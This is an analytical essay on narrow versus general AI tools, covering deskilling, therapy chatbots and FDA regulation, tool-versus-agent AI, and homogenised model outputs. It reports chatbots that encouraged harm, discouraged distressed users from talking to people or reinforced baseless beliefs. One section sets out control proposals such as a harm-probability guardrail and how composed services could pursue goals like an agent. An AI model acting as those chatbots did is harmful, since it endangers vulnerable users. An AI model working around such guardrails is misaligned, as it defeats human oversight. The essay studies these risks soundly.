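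Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

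The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The researchers had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

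Other evidence also leaves open whether these systems deskill doctors. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, and unusually high rates often drop back by chance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal".

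If AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may have lost attention more than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Three months also seems a short time to forget skills built up over an average of almost 28 years. A missed adenoma has the same consequences for the patient either way, though attention might recover faster than lost knowledge.

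The original argument focuses on framing and judging and gives too little weight to the work in between. The Polish doctors still judged what the AI marked, but the AI took over part of the search, and finding adenomas depends on searching well. A narrow tool protects only the skills that it leaves to its user. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, another narrow system without a chat window. The American aviation regulator advised pilots to use it less so that they could still fly safely if it failed. The example of spreadsheets makes the argument look stronger than it is, because few people mind becoming slower at adding up columns.

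### Tools that withhold answers

GPT Tutor probably protected learning because students still had to do the algebra themselves. People who already have a skill could likewise do some of their work without the tool, but that may not be enough to preserve it. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest testing "cognitive forcing", which makes users think for themselves at a set point, for example by having them commit to a judgment before they see the AI's.

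A practical weakness of such designs is that people may stop using them. The students in Turkey and Switzerland had no alternative. The Turkish laptops opened directly on the tutoring program, and staff kept students off other sites. Favero and colleagues banned every other source of help. At home, a student who gets only a hint from one program can get the full answer from another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added study modes to their general assistants, but a student can leave these whenever the questions become annoying.

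There is some evidence that people find this kind of help frustrating. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype writing tool with a Socratic chatbot. The chatbot prompted some reflection ("let me think for myself") but also asked questions that users felt they had already dealt with. In the Swiss study, three students spent most of their conversations off topic, trying to hack the chatbot or asking it to write the essay. Favero and colleagues also cite a study by Jansen and others of more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after receiving AI feedback.

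Favero and colleagues are more optimistic, because students did not rate MAIKE reliably lower than the control chatbot. But both chatbots withheld answers, so the ratings can't show how students would have felt about one that gave them. Turkish students spent more time with GPT Tutor, which is encouraging, but they too had no alternative. The objection is therefore strongest for people who study alone. A school or hospital can choose the tool and require people to use it, though this somewhat limits their freedom to work as they like.

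Many people also have good reason to want just the answer. A tenant who writes one letter to a landlord in ten years loses very little by not learning housing law. A trainee lawyer who asks for the same letter may lose practice that the job requires, including practice at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. A general assistant often can't tell these two users apart from the request alone, so the trainee has to choose the slower kind of help. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, which suggests that the trainee may not realise when to do so.

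## What narrow scope makes possible: testing, accountability and limits on action

Teachers could write solutions for GPT Tutor because they knew in advance which problems its users would face, but nobody could write them for every request that ChatGPT receives. Narrow scope therefore offers a protection separate from any effect on skill. If a developer can list what a tool accepts, what it returns and what people may use it for, others can check the tool against that list.

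Suppose the legal form for deposit disputes asks five questions, each with ten possible answers. That makes 100,000 combinations, and a computer can run all of them and compare each result with the rule the form is supposed to apply. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word chat messages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. A chatbot's developer has to test a sample and hope that the model handles the rest equally well.

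A defined purpose also makes it easier to hold someone accountable after release. A regulator can ask for evidence that the form calculates deductions correctly, and a tenant who loses money because of a wrong calculation can point to what the vendor promised. General assistants come with no comparable promise about housing law. Ghosh and colleagues see an accountability gap when people use these assistants for care, because it is hard to say who is responsible for bad advice. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for how blame can fall on the user, who may already be vulnerable.

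How much protection a tool gains depends on what its maker has fixed in advance.

| Product | Purpose | What the user can enter | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit form | One kind of legal claim | Fixed fields | A figure and a letter, produced by a rule |
| Woebot, a therapy chatbot that closed in 2025 | Anxiety and related problems | Replies along a decision tree | Mostly text written in advance |
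| Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot | Depression, anxiety and eating disorders | Anything | Text that a model generates |
| ChatGPT | Almost anything | Anything | Generated text and, increasingly, actions |

Therabot has a narrow purpose, but its inputs and outputs are nearly as open as ChatGPT's. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist who helped develop it, said that "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back".

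### From homework to a crisis

A student might ask a general assistant for help with an essay late at night and mention that she can't concentrate. A few messages later she says she has hardly slept for a week, and then that she no longer wants to be alive. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues call this "progressive conversational escalation". They attribute it to a chat that is always available, takes no effort to continue and feels social, with replies that tend to go along with what the user has just said. Because the student never switches products, nobody has to consider whether this one is suitable for her.

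The available surveys don't follow individual conversations in this way, but they find people treating emotional support as one more use of a general tool. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students and 276 members of the public who had used chatbots for this purpose. ChatGPT was used by 96% of the students and 87% of the public. Of the students, 29% said they used chatbots for mental health because they used them for everything.

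Crises are a tiny share of what general assistants handle, but they still involve many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). That is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users.

### The Therabot trial

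Therabot has the strongest trial evidence of any purpose-built alternative that generates its own replies. Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing it since 2019 and trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *NEJM AI* published the results of their randomised trial in March 2025.

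The team recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at high risk of an eating disorder. In all three groups, Therabot's users improved significantly more than those on the waiting list.

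The percentages measure users' change from their own starting point, so they include any improvement that time alone would have brought. People on the waiting list received no attention, so the trial can't show whether Therabot works better than ChatGPT or regular, friendly phone calls from a stranger. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends larger trials that compare such tools with another active treatment. It also notes that the people in Therabot's eating-disorder group were at risk but did not have an established disorder.

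A human monitored every interaction with the software and intervened when a reply was harmful or had no basis in evidence, according to Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. These events were rare, since users sent about 26,000 messages. But at the same rate per person, a service with a million users would need more than a quarter of a million interventions over a similar period.

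The improvement the researchers measured therefore came from Therabot and its supervisors together. Heinz concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Therabot's defined purpose made supervision easier. The team knew which dangers to look for and built in a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. They could also judge replies against established therapeutic practice, and more than 90% met that standard in tests of earlier versions. A general assistant's developer could apply the same standard to conversations about depression, but would first have to identify them.

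### General chatbots used for the same purpose

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made the comparison with a general chatbot that the Therabot trial lacked, though with a different app and fewer people. They assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind, ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model, or no treatment. ChatMind is a specialised product built on a general model. It follows solution-focused therapy, which helps a person find a small practical step towards a goal.

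Compared with no treatment, both chatbots lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation (0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any of the four measures. A larger share of users completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), but ChatMind tracked its users automatically, while ChatGPT's users only had to confirm each week that they had done their sessions.

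Kuta and colleagues sized their trial to detect a very large effect, so they could have missed a modest advantage for either product. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Their result suggests a specialised product may add little for people with mild problems. It can't show which product is safer in a crisis, because they reported no safety incidents in any group.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people at much higher risk. All 202 participants were American adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters found their conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. Yet 54% had at some point experienced at least one of three AI behaviours that the researchers class as facilitating harm: encouraging or normalising something harmful,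 discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing a baseless belief.

That share was 44% among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among those who had them, and 90% among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital during the year. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits. How much a person used AI did not explain the difference in harms. Participants described their own experiences at a single point in time, and someone in severe distress may say things that draw worse replies or may read the same reply differently. Still, a developer who tested a chatbot only on average users would miss most of this.

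The maker of a specialised tool has to say whom it is for, and could in principle test how it affects those people. But Varadarajan and colleagues point out that clinical trials of such tools tend to leave out people with acute or high-risk conditions. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 adults who used a model designed for mental health, but had no comparison group. There is little evidence on how either specialised tools or general-purpose chatbots affect the people most at risk.

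### Why Woebot closed, and what regulators require

American law classifies software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression must therefore satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A company that sells a general assistant usually has no such duty, even if some of its customers use it to treat their depression.

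The chatbot Woebot appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Because it mostly followed decision trees, a reviewer could read much of what it might say before any patient saw it. In 2021 the FDA gave one of Woebot Health's products, for depression after childbirth, a "breakthrough" designation, which offers promising devices a faster review. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company would retire the app on 30 June 2025.

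*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. These were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. When it did, it found that the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products based on large language models. Darcy kept the company going with a team of nine to build a different product outside the FDA's remit. The therapy chatbot that was easiest to check therefore closed partly because of regulatory costs, while its former users could still use ChatGPT.

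A smaller company, Yara AI, closed its therapy chatbot later in 2025 for a different reason. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood wrote that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous", as quoted in Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). The company had also run out of money. Braidwood told Fortune (2025) that he doubted whether models trained on the whole internet and adjusted afterwards were the right basis for such a product. If he is right, a general model given a narrow purpose can still do too much.

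The FDA has still not approved any product of this kind. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, none of them generative AI for a mental-health condition. The approved digital treatments are narrower and do not hold conversations. In July 2026, for example, the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription product for certain symptoms of schizophrenia.

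In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper ranks each function of a product by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, since evidence about the underlying model would not be enough. The agency also asks how a manufacturer should detect and respond to another company's updates to that model.

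The paper considers "competency-based" testing before a product goes on sale, which suggests examining a device's skill across a range of cases because nobody can check every output. MedTech Dive reports that even the limits of the intended use are hard to establish, because such devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and give varying outputs. The FDA states on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. For now, companies must provide the usual evidence of safety and effectiveness, without official instructions on how to do so for a chatbot.

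Some American states have acted faster. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, described a patchwork of new laws on apps that offer AI "therapy", and reported that developers, policymakers and mental-health advocates found it insufficient. Illinois and Nevada, for example, barred companies from offering AI as mental-health treatment. Because such laws depend on what a product claims to be, they most affect specialised tools that state their purpose openly.

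### When the narrow tool turns people away

A tool with firm limits has to stop when a conversation crosses them, and in emotional support this tends to happen when the user most needs help. Therabot's crisis button is a sensible precaution, but it can feel like a refusal to someone who opened the app to avoid making a crisis call.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% of participants said they turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person, which was the most common reason. About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have had nobody else to watch him if his carer had been admitted to hospital.

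The survey also asked people to rank six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Participants who had not had such thoughts in the past year ranked replies that offered crisis resources or a handover to a human an average of 1.30 places higher than replies that continued the conversation. Among participants with two or more signs of high risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. These preferences affect whether people come back to a tool, though they don't show which reply is safest.

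In one survey, nearly everyone who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support thought it should do so. Yet people who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds that the user contacted someone they trusted. The survey can't establish cause, because the chatbot may have made that suggestion to people who had already mentioned a friend. Still, the results give designers a reason to test more than whether a helpline number appears.

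The other drawback is that a safeguard in a specialised app protects only the people who use that app. The Belgian students most often chose chatbots for their constant availability, which a general assistant already offers on their phones. Better access to care might not change this much either, since 71% of the American participants were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. General assistants therefore need crisis measures as well.

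Protection comes from having a defined duty, and narrowing the whole product is only one way to create one. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. A duty like that is specific enough to test and enforce, even in a product that will discuss anything.

### Tools, services and a scientist that does not act

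The FDA's scale from information to autonomous action resembles a distinction writers on AI risk have drawn for much more powerful systems. They worry that a highly capable AI might pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend and could not stop.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the institute, which studied this danger, had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Both can calculate which action would best achieve an aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with reasons and alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route but does not drive the car.

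Tool AI protects people only as far as they can understand what it proposes. A driver can judge a suggested route at a glance and loses little by ignoring it. But a plan for reorganising a hospital's drug supply might have thousands of steps, and a manager who approves it without reading it has kept very little control.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each delivering a defined result with limited time and resources. If people needed a translator for a rare language, some services would gather data, others would design and train a model, and others would test it. Together the services could eventually handle almost any task, because they could keep producing new services. No single system would need broad, lasting goals of its own. Developers could also have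 one service check another's work. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues propose a similar modular infrastructure, with components that can be tested separately.

The difficulty arises when narrow services are connected. To organise a large project, some service has to break the goal into tasks, assign them, check the results and retry any that fail. The combined system may then pursue the goal as persistently as a single agent would, although none of its parts does. Testing the parts separately would not reveal this, just as inspecting every component of a car would not show how the car handles on ice. Somebody would have to test the whole system, whose range of uses might be as open as a general assistant's.

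Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a third approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its own uncertainty. Its subject matter could be as broad as science. The researchers want to restrict its goals and its means of acting, so their proposal limits action without narrowing scope.

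Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and the system would block the action if

P(harm | action, situation) > limit

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database, and Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm. A limit of 0.1% would block the deletion. The rule depends on an accurate estimate, and someone still has to define harm and choose the limit. Even a predictor that takes no actions itself could also become part of an agent if a short program repeatedly asked it which step would most probably achieve a goal and then carried out each answer.

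### Whether agents displace tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already given the best-known reply to such proposals in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that a tool has to wait for a person to read, decide and act, so a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. He also argues that a system will learn more if it can choose what to look up, which experiment to run or which calculation to spend time on than if it passively receives data. He concludes that agents will beat tools even at giving answers, and that people who prefer tools will lose out to competitors who don't.

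Some later developments fit his reply. Ordinary subscribers can now buy personal agents, and OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT around delegated work. Assistants that choose which pages to search also answer many questions better than a model that can't look anything up. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians using AI did worse than many AI systems did alone, which also fits his economic argument.

But the spread of agents is weaker evidence than it looks that they displace tools. AlphaFold and the new hurricane models remain in use, and a protein model would gain little from an agent's abilities, such as sending email. Agents also use narrow tools for parts of their work. Vendors have kept some limits on action too, since a Dot must ask its owner before it permanently deletes data. And sales show what companies find profitable, not which system serves its users best or can be trusted with more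 power.

One Dot draws on several models, so the same product can evidently combine Drexler's division into services with the single agent he hoped to make unnecessary.

Branwen takes the competition as given. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) question its direction in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper that Avijit Ghosh and Margaret Mitchell, among others, also signed. They argue that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, so the shared goal hides disagreements about what researchers should build and for whom. They call it "generality debt" when developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. Developers still have to make those decisions later, when people may already depend on the system. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a say for more of the people affected.

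The use of ChatGPT for emotional support looks like a debt of this kind. Its makers did not have to specify a therapeutic purpose before millions of people were using it for one. Persuading researchers to adopt narrower goals would not by itself change what customers buy, and rules can change that only if they apply to the products people use. The FDA's demand for evidence has kept generative therapy chatbots off its list of approved devices, but people in distress still turn to general assistants.

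## Whether many products give many answers

Developers with more varied goals might build more varied products, but those products could still give much the same answers. The tenant with the withheld deposit might ask a general assistant, a legal app and a consumer-rights bot the same question, get the same reply from each, and feel reassured. If all three run on one model, the second and third replies add very little evidence that the first is right.

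Homogenisation is the growing similarity of what different people write, think or decide when they use the same or similar models. One cause is that a single model gives many users similar answers, so a thousand people who ask it for a slogan get variations on a few ideas. A second cause is that different models give similar answers, so people get similar slogans even from rival products. Competition between vendors can offset the first cause but not the second.

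### How alike the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers. They collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer from real chatbot logs and chose 100 to test on more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of random variation.

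To compare the answers, the researchers had another model turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two answers with embeddings a and b is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The 50 answers from a given model to a given question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

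Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers on a chart, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues cite this as evidence that all the models gave one of two answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked this by having Claude Fable 5 label the image in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, and many other images appeared rarely. In 750 answers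 from 15 newer models, the river's share was 81%. The two-answer description is therefore wrong, although a large majority of answers in both sets used a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a more serious objection to the comparison with random pairs. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but a good part of the high scores comes from answering the same question.

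Neither study shows whether people would have been more original. Human writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts from crowdworkers, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do include a human comparison, though on simpler tasks. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork. The main comparison used one model from each of seven companies. The models matched or beat people on individual originality, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Telling the models to be more creative helped only slightly. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

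Those models date from 2024, and newer ones don't seem to differ more from one another. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance (one minus similarity) between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 questions from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers did not control for the length or layout of the answers, so some of the convergence may be in style.

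### From similar answers to similar ideas

People don't have to accept what a model suggests, so similar answers need not lead to similar work. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) ran an early test of this with ChatGPT 3.5 in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. They analysed the ideas of 33 people who had eight minutes for each task, such as making a soft toy more fun or imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Everyone did half the tasks with ChatGPT and half with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints such as "Turn it upside down".

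People's ideas were closer to the average of the whole group's ideas when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards (a distance of 0.24, against 0.28). Yet each person's own list was about as varied with either tool. Anderson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was giving different people similar suggestions. Someone can notice and correct repetition in their own list, but they can't see when a stranger has written the same thing. People also produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT, so from their point of view it was working well.

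The cards were the same for everyone too, so a shared tool doesn't always make people's ideas alike. The researchers suggest that a cryptic card leaves most of the work to the reader, whereas ChatGPT supplies something that already looks finished. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the group difference only just reached statistical significance and the two tools did not differ significantly in the number of ideas that only one person came up with.

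A later paper, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenising effect. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at a third of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger in tasks that narrowly constrained the ideas people could offer, and it may persist after people stop using AI.

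How people use the model also matters. In a preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. AI ideas made the collection of metaphors less varied, while polishing preserved its variety. But AI ideas also raised the ratings of individual writers' work, so most writers had a reason to use them despite the group's loss of variety. Non-native speakers who used their own language improved both their ratings and the group's variety.

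This partly supports critics of the chatbot, because a writing tool that works only on the user's own draft could preserve variety that an idea generator on the same model would reduce. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests that one system could also preserve variety by offering ideas in several characters. The metaphor experiment gives reason for caution, because when models from three families simulated the writers using personas based on their real backgrounds, every simulated collection was less varied than every human one.

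### When everyone uses the same judge

Similar mistakes about people do more harm than similar metaphors. Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued that employers who share a hiring algorithm can end up worse off. Bommasani and others (2022) were concerned with the applicants. Someone whom one recruiter underrates can normally try another, but if all the recruiters use one model, the same person may fail everywhere for the same reason.

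Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions scored by 20 language models. Suppose 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview. Some of this exclusion may be fair, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

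The results change in a version of the simulation where firms have to fill their posts. Each firm can hire only one person, and when a candidate with many offers takes one, the other firms move down their lists. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the most favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest models, which made more similar errors than a random selection of models but were more accurate. Choosing a worse model for the sake of variety can therefore leave firms worse off.

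Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. But more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's rates may differ.

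A customer who tries a second product for another opinion may get the same wrong answer. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave identical answers to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Asking one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, a judge marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models.

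### Three tools, three opinions

Suppose the tenant asks three tools whether the landlord may deduct the cost of repainting, and each tool is wrong 10% of the time on such yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the tools share one model and always err together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single tool. Real tools probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine that with probability 0.6 the three share one draw, so that they are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. The chance of a joint failure is then

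0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0604, or about 6%

| | Independent errors | Mixture | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tools wrong | 0.1% | 6% | 10% |
| At least two wrong, so a majority vote fails | 2.8% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Share of one tool's errors that another tool would contradict | 99% | 40% | 0% |

The last row matters most for contestability. If the tools were independent, at least one of the others would almost always disagree with a wrong answer, which would warn the tenant. In the mixture, all the others agree with 60% of any one tool's errors.

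The 0.6 is an illustration and is unrelated to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured. That figure is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both fail. To fill in the table for real tools, someone would have to count how often those tools fail on the same questions.

### A hundred products on one model

A hundred specialised products built on one vendor's model may differ in layout, tone and sources but share the model's blind spots. If the model has learned an outdated rule about deposits, a housing app, a tenants' helpline bot and a letter-writing tool can all repeat it. The number of products is therefore a poor measure of how much their answers vary. Multi-persona interfaces have the same problem, since they typically run every persona on the same underlying model.

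Products from different vendors can still give similar answers. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, overlapping tuning methods and similar model designs. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI models' legal judgments, gives similar reasons and names Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers may draw on. These causes lie in how the models are built, so replacing the chat window with forms and sliders would not remove them.

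Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find out which stage of training is responsible. They used about 1,000 examples to train a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow instructions. Thirty of these examples showed how to write a metaphor, but none of the thirty was about time or used a river. The trained model still used one image especially often for most of the topics they tested, and for time that image was the river.

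Fortier and colleagues then tried to give the model a new favourite image. After training on a single example that compared time to a sandwich, the model never used the sandwich and used a river in 48% of its metaphors. Changing this habit took five to seven copies of the example. But a single example with an image the model already favoured made that image more frequent. They conclude that this stage of training reveals and amplifies preferences the model acquired earlier, in training on general text. Commercial developers do far more training than this, so they may be able to change more. But a company that lightly adapts somebody else's model to housing law will probably inherit most of its habits.

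Later training may narrow the answers further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with those of the automatic scorers that developers use in training. The scorers' ratings matched people's less closely on answers that people considered about equally good. A model trained on such scores could come to favour one answer over another that its users consider just as good.

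Real differences between products have to come from something they don't share, and sources are the easiest place to start. A legal app that looks up the current statute can correct an outdated rule in the model's memory, and better sources were the clearest advantage of the specialised products for lawyers and doctors. But if several apps use the same model, it may misread the statute in all of them. Separate training data makes a bigger difference, especially if it includes material that is rare in the training data of general models, such as a court's unpublished records or writing in a less common language.

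A tool that uses a different method can be an even better check. The deposit form described earlier applies a fixed rule, so it fails when someone has entered the rule wrongly or left out a field, and a language model isn't particularly likely to fail in the same cases. A tenant who compares a chatbot's answer with the form's may learn more than one who asks a second chatbot. For creative work, prompts can help to a degree. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that were startling or different from the usual ones, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

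Before paying for a second tool, buyers could give both tools the same questions with known answers and check for shared errors. Kim and colleagues urge the organisations that rank models to publish such comparisons routinely, since they already have the data.

### When agreement is welcome

If the law gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit, every tool should answer 30 days, and any other answer is an error. Wenger and Kenett point out that well-trained models should give similar answers to factual questions, so they looked for variety only in creative ones. Kim and colleagues likewise counted only agreement on wrong answers. Models that improve will agree more often because they are right more often.

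When several tools agree, users can't tell from the agreement alone whether the answer is right. If three tools run on the same model and all give the answer "30 days", the tenant has little more assurance than one tool would provide. A single link to the statute would settle the question.

Many questions have several defensible answers, and on these, agreement between tools can mislead even when none of them has made a mistake. Whether the tenant should sue, settle or let the matter go depends on how much the money matters to them, how they feel about going to court and whether they need a reference from the landlord. A tenants' union and a cautious friend might well give different advice. If three apps built on the same model all recommend settling, the tenant may mistake that model's usual advice for a consensus.

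## Several viewpoints in one interface

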